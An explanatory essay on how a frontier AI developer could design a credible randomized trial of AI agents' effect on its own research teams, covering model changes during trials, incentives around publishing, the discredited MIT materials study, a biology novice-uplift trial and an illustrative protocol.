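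OpenAI warns that some of the rise in its success rates may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae. Suppose agents did only two kinds of task, monitoring training runs (79% success at OpenAI) and writing code for systems that run finished models (25%). If monitoring grew from a fifth to two-fifths of the tasks, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation can also hide improvement, since people may delegate harder tasks as they come to trust the agents.

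OpenAI's earlier figures also depended on an AI classifier that judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents fail more often on those tasks than on the others, the published success rates are too high.

In a trial, the company could still use these measures to check whether the treated teams used agents more than the controls did, which it needs to know before it can interpret a small effect. But it would have to compare the two groups' results to measure the effect.

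### A new model every few months

A model can change during the trial even if the company has specified it carefully. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed raised this as a major problem, and it is the only one of the paper's nine challenges rated as specific to language models. One expert, who was planning a cybersecurity study, noticed that a publicly available model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name hadn't changed. The researchers could no longer get the earlier version. A provider can cause similar effects by changing its instructions to the model, the safety filters or the tools.

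Paskov and colleagues distinguish two ways an AI system can change during a study. If only some participants in a group get a new version, the group no longer receives a single treatment, which could make the comparison invalid. If everyone switches at once, the comparison may remain valid, but it measures the effect of a changing system over that period instead of the effect of one model.

Long trials are more likely to have this problem. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* lists new model families in April, July and early September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 18 November. A six-month trial that started in June would have spanned three releases. Employees may get new models earlier than customers.

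One remedy is to use the same model version throughout a study, and Paskov and colleagues' experts suggest asking providers to keep that version available. An AI developer can do this more easily than an outside researcher because it controls its own models, but it also has to freeze the agent software and its settings. The company then knows which treatment it tested and can repeat the trial later. But by the time the results arrive, staff elsewhere in the company may have moved on to a better model. Participants may also resent using the old model, or secretly switch to the new one.

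The alternative is to test a policy, such as "use the newest model approved for internal work, starting within a week of its release". Testing a policy is closer to how a developer works, and the result includes the time people lose adjusting to each new model. But the result also depends on which models came out during the trial. If a weak model multiplied output by 1.2 for three months and a strong one by 1.8 for the next three, the average of 1.5 would not match the effect of either model, and would be a poor estimate for a period with different releases.

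A company can combine the two by testing the policy against a frozen version. In the following example, the company randomly assigns each new research question either to its newest model or to the one it had when the trial began. The figures are average grades for the answers.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 10 | 12 |
| Newest model | 12 | 18 |
| Ratio | 1.2 | 1.5 |

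The frozen group also improved, perhaps because staff had become better at using agents. The new model therefore accounts for only part of the rise from 12 to 18. The newest model's advantage over the frozen one grew from 1.2 to 1.5.

The policy also has to cover models that the company withdraws. In the week after OpenAI tightened security for Astra in August 2026, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and increases for other models offset most of the decline. If a trial had required teams to use Astra, some might have had to switch models or change their experiments. A policy of using the newest model that security rules allow would still work, as long as the company recorded which model each team used and when.

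## Could an AI developer run a trial that outsiders would believe?

No frontier developer appears to have published a randomized trial of AI access across its own research teams. Google's trial came fairly close, but it gave 96 software engineers a single coding task. A company may have run a larger trial without publishing the result. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the people running them, and three of those studies were unlikely ever to be published, for proprietary or security reasons.

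A developer is better placed to run such a trial than most employers because it decides who can use which model, allocates the compute, and already logs its staff's work. The eightfold increase that Kwa analysed, for example, came from Anthropic's records of merged code. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts suggested that companies coordinate their phased rollouts with academics, which would supply a comparison with little extra effort.

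### Who wants which answer?

A company that can run a trial may not want to publish the result. A large effect could impress investors, which matters to companies preparing to sell shares, such as Anthropic. But it would also be evidence that the company had crossed a safety threshold like the one in Anthropic's policy, and it could alarm regulators. A small effect would embarrass a company that sells AI agents to other companies' engineers, though it would support a claim that dangerous acceleration is still some way off. Outsiders therefore can't assume that a developer's figure is too high, because the company may prefer a different answer for each audience.

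Chan and colleagues see a similar problem with trials that compare people, agents and the two together. If people with AI do far better than AI alone, that could undermine the marketing of agents. If AI alone does best, that could raise fears about unemployment or about AI progress running out of control. They also expect companies to willingly share strong results on AI research benchmarks, but warn that companies could leave out weak ones.

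A developer might also withhold results to avoid helping its competitors. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment partly to avoid helping other developers go faster. This reason is weaker for a trial, because a ratio and its confidence interval show how much the agents helped without revealing which training methods the teams found with them.

### Is a trial worth the trouble?

The main argument for a trial is that the alternatives are weak. In the report on its survey of technical workers, METR calls surveys "flawed but useful" and notes that data from widespread use of AI cost little to collect and cover many tasks but usually suffer from selection effects. A developer that has promised to act when AI doubles its pace of research needs better evidence. A trial would also show how far staff had misjudged their own gains, at least for the tool it tested.

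The argument against a trial is that it would reveal too little to justify running it. The company would probably have a newer model before the results arrived. With a few dozen teams, the estimate could be too imprecise to change any decision, and spillovers could bias it in either direction. If the company withheld the details, outsiders would have to take its word for the result, which would leave them little better off than a survey would.

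These objections are strong against a trial that makes half of a company work without AI for months, but much weaker when a company has too little compute to give everyone its newest model at once, because some people would have to wait anyway. The lost output would also be small if the control group were small and kept older models. Anthropic in particular would find it awkward to object to a delay of a few days, since its chief executive called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures can catch up.

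The secrecy objection is the hardest to answer. A 2024 economics paper shows what can go wrong when outsiders can't check where a trial's data came from.

### A trial at an unnamed company

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper that described a randomized rollout of an AI tool among 1,018 scientists in the laboratory of a large, unnamed American company. The tool suggested recipes for new materials. Teams with the tool supposedly produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and generated 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data*.

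The paper offered almost exactly the evidence people wanted about AI and research, and it spread quickly. Leading MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service both cited it.

*An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Dugan and Lahart, describes how the study was discredited. In January 2025, the computer scientist Charles Elkan wrote to Acemoglu and Autor with his doubts. The technology seemed too good for its supposed date, and he couldn't see why a company would keep such a valuable tool secret. Later that month, the materials company Corning complained to a United Nations agency about the web address corningresearch.com. The agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. Acemoglu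 and Autor took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee in February.

On 16 May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in "the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It also asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the public repository where Toner-Rodgers had posted it (*Assuring an accurate research record*, 2025). Privacy rules prevented MIT from publishing its review's findings. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them, after the company tried to pull out. But Corning and 3M, the two American companies that Elkan thought large enough, told Dugan and Lahart that they had run no such experiment and had given Toner-Rodgers no data.

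The paper described a large sample, random assignment and several measures of research output, so readers who checked only the design would have found little to object to. But in the blog post *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a materials scientist points out that nearly every result was clear and statistically significant, which is rare in a trial of something so complex, and asks why a company would run an elaborate experiment on its own staff and then hand the data anonymously to one student. Dugan and Lahart found that the number of teams had changed from 421 in an April draft to 221 in September.

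A randomized trial is only as trustworthy as the source of its data. Confirmation from a named company that the trial took place would have been better evidence than any of the paper's statistical tests. An AI developer would provide that confirmation by publishing a trial under its own name. Outsiders would still depend on the developer to report which teams it had assigned to which group, which results it had left out, and whether it had run other trials with less favorable results.

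### 153 novices and four new models

A trial in biology shows how researchers can make their work easier to check. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to test whether AI helps novices with skills that someone could misuse to make a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked independently in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

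The researchers registered their main outcome in advance: whether a participant completed three core tasks. They registered their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group, and assessors judged each attempt without knowing whether the participant had used AI. The study computers and network blocked AI for the control group. Four people in that group still reported using it occasionally, but excluding them didn't change any conclusion.

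Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the controls. With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed any effect smaller than a tripling of the completion rate. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because the researchers had registered their plans, readers can tell that the pooled analysis was not part of them and give it less weight.

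In a post for METR, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, but he considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since a team of four had to concentrate on it for over a year. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker benchmark tests that companies can run on every new model.

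The trial is still useful although newer models have replaced the ones it tested. It established how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about, giving researchers a baseline for later results. The result also surprised most of the experts and experienced forecasters who had tried to predict it, and several lowered their estimates of the risk.

A baseline from an AI developer would go out of date sooner, because next year's control teams would start with better code and work on different problems. Forecasts of the trial's result might stay useful longer, because if staff and outside assessors recorded them beforehand, the company would learn whose judgment to trust about the next model.

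### Four things to agree beforehand

The company would have to register the participating teams, main outcome, method of analysis and end date before the trial produces any data, because a company that logs everything can see how a trial is going from its first week. Without such a plan, it could measure many outcomes and report the best one. If a tool has no effect and the company tests ten unrelated outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level.

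A company can register its plan for a trial without making the plan public. It publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file containing the plan, and gives the file to an outside party. Anyone who later sees the file can recalculate the code, which would be different if the company had changed a single word. The company should also announce the trial publicly at the start. Otherwise it could register five trials and report only the one whose result it liked.

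An outside party should also assign the teams at random and keep the original list of assignments. A company that made its own assignments could quietly redo them until its strongest teams got the tool. The company will have to see the list to switch on the right accounts, but it can't alter the outside party's copy. If a team later drops out or merges with another, the outside party can check that the analysis still counts it in its original group.

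The third safeguard is an audit of the logs. The auditor picks records at random from the company's dataset and checks them against the original systems. If the company had altered 10% of the records, a sample of 30 would include at least one altered record 96% of the time. The auditor could also compare the logs with records the company keeps for other purposes, such as payroll and compute bills. An audit can show that the numbers are genuine, but not that they measure research progress.

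Finally, the company must agree in advance to publish a summary whatever the result. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts said contracts can protect the right to publish, but how good the terms are depends on how much the researchers need the developer. Even an unpaid assessor such as METR has some reason not to upset a company if it hopes for access again.

The summary can be short, but it should include the number of teams assigned and analysed, how long they worked, which models they used, the main estimate with its interval, and every departure from the plan. Another expert complained that developers' published accounts of such studies often omit whether participants had a day or a week. A few reviewers could see more sensitive evidence under a confidentiality agreement and then indicate which of their conclusions depend on it, as METR tried to do in its review of Anthropic's February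 risk report. Anthropic has also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and these evaluators could hold the assignment list and check the logs.

### An illustrative protocol

The protocol below is only an illustration. It imagines a developer with 100 research teams of about equal size.

| Part of the trial | Choice |
|---|---|
| Unit | 40 teams that share little code with one another, sorted into sets of four with similar earlier output |
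| Groups | In each set, two teams chosen by lot get the newest agents approved for internal work, and two use the agents of a year ago |
| Compute | A fixed quota for each team, based on its past use, which also has to cover running its agents |
| Duration | Two weeks of practice and twelve weeks of measured work, after which every team gets the newest agents |
| Main outcome | The value of one research report per team, in a standard format and with a length limit |
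| Other outcomes | Improvements adopted within six months and confirmed in a rerun, experiments run, and hours spent reviewing other teams' code |
| Outside party | Keeps the registered plan and the assignment list, audits the logs, and publishes the summary |

Graders from teams outside the trial would score the reports without knowing which agents each team had used. They would compare each report with a reference report worth 100 points, so a report they considered twice as valuable would get 200. They would also score a report on each team's work from the previous quarter, to adjust for differences between teams that existed before the trial.

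The 20 control teams would use year-old agents, so nobody would have to work without AI. If the newest agents made teams 1.5 times as productive as the old ones did, the company would lose about five days of its total output over the 14 weeks.

Assuming teams vary as much as in the earlier examples, this trial could reliably detect an effect only if the newest agents made the reports at least 1.9 times as valuable. If it found a factor of 2, the 95% interval would run from about 1.3 to 3.1. The company could then claim that, over these twelve weeks, its newest agents made these teams' reports more valuable than year-old agents would have with the same compute, probably by a substantial margin.

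If the trial found no difference, the interval would run from about 0.6 to 1.6, which would still count against any claim that a year of better agents had doubled what these teams produce. Neither result would measure how much AI speeds up the company's research, because the trial fixes each team's compute, leaves out the teams that maintain shared code, and can't detect gains that both groups share.

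Running the trial twice a year, as Righetti suggests for biology, would make the estimate more precise. If the company randomized again each time, four trials over two years would narrow the interval for the average effect to about 25% in either direction. That average would measure the gain from a year's improvement in agents across several generations of models, so it would be less likely to be out of date when the company published it.
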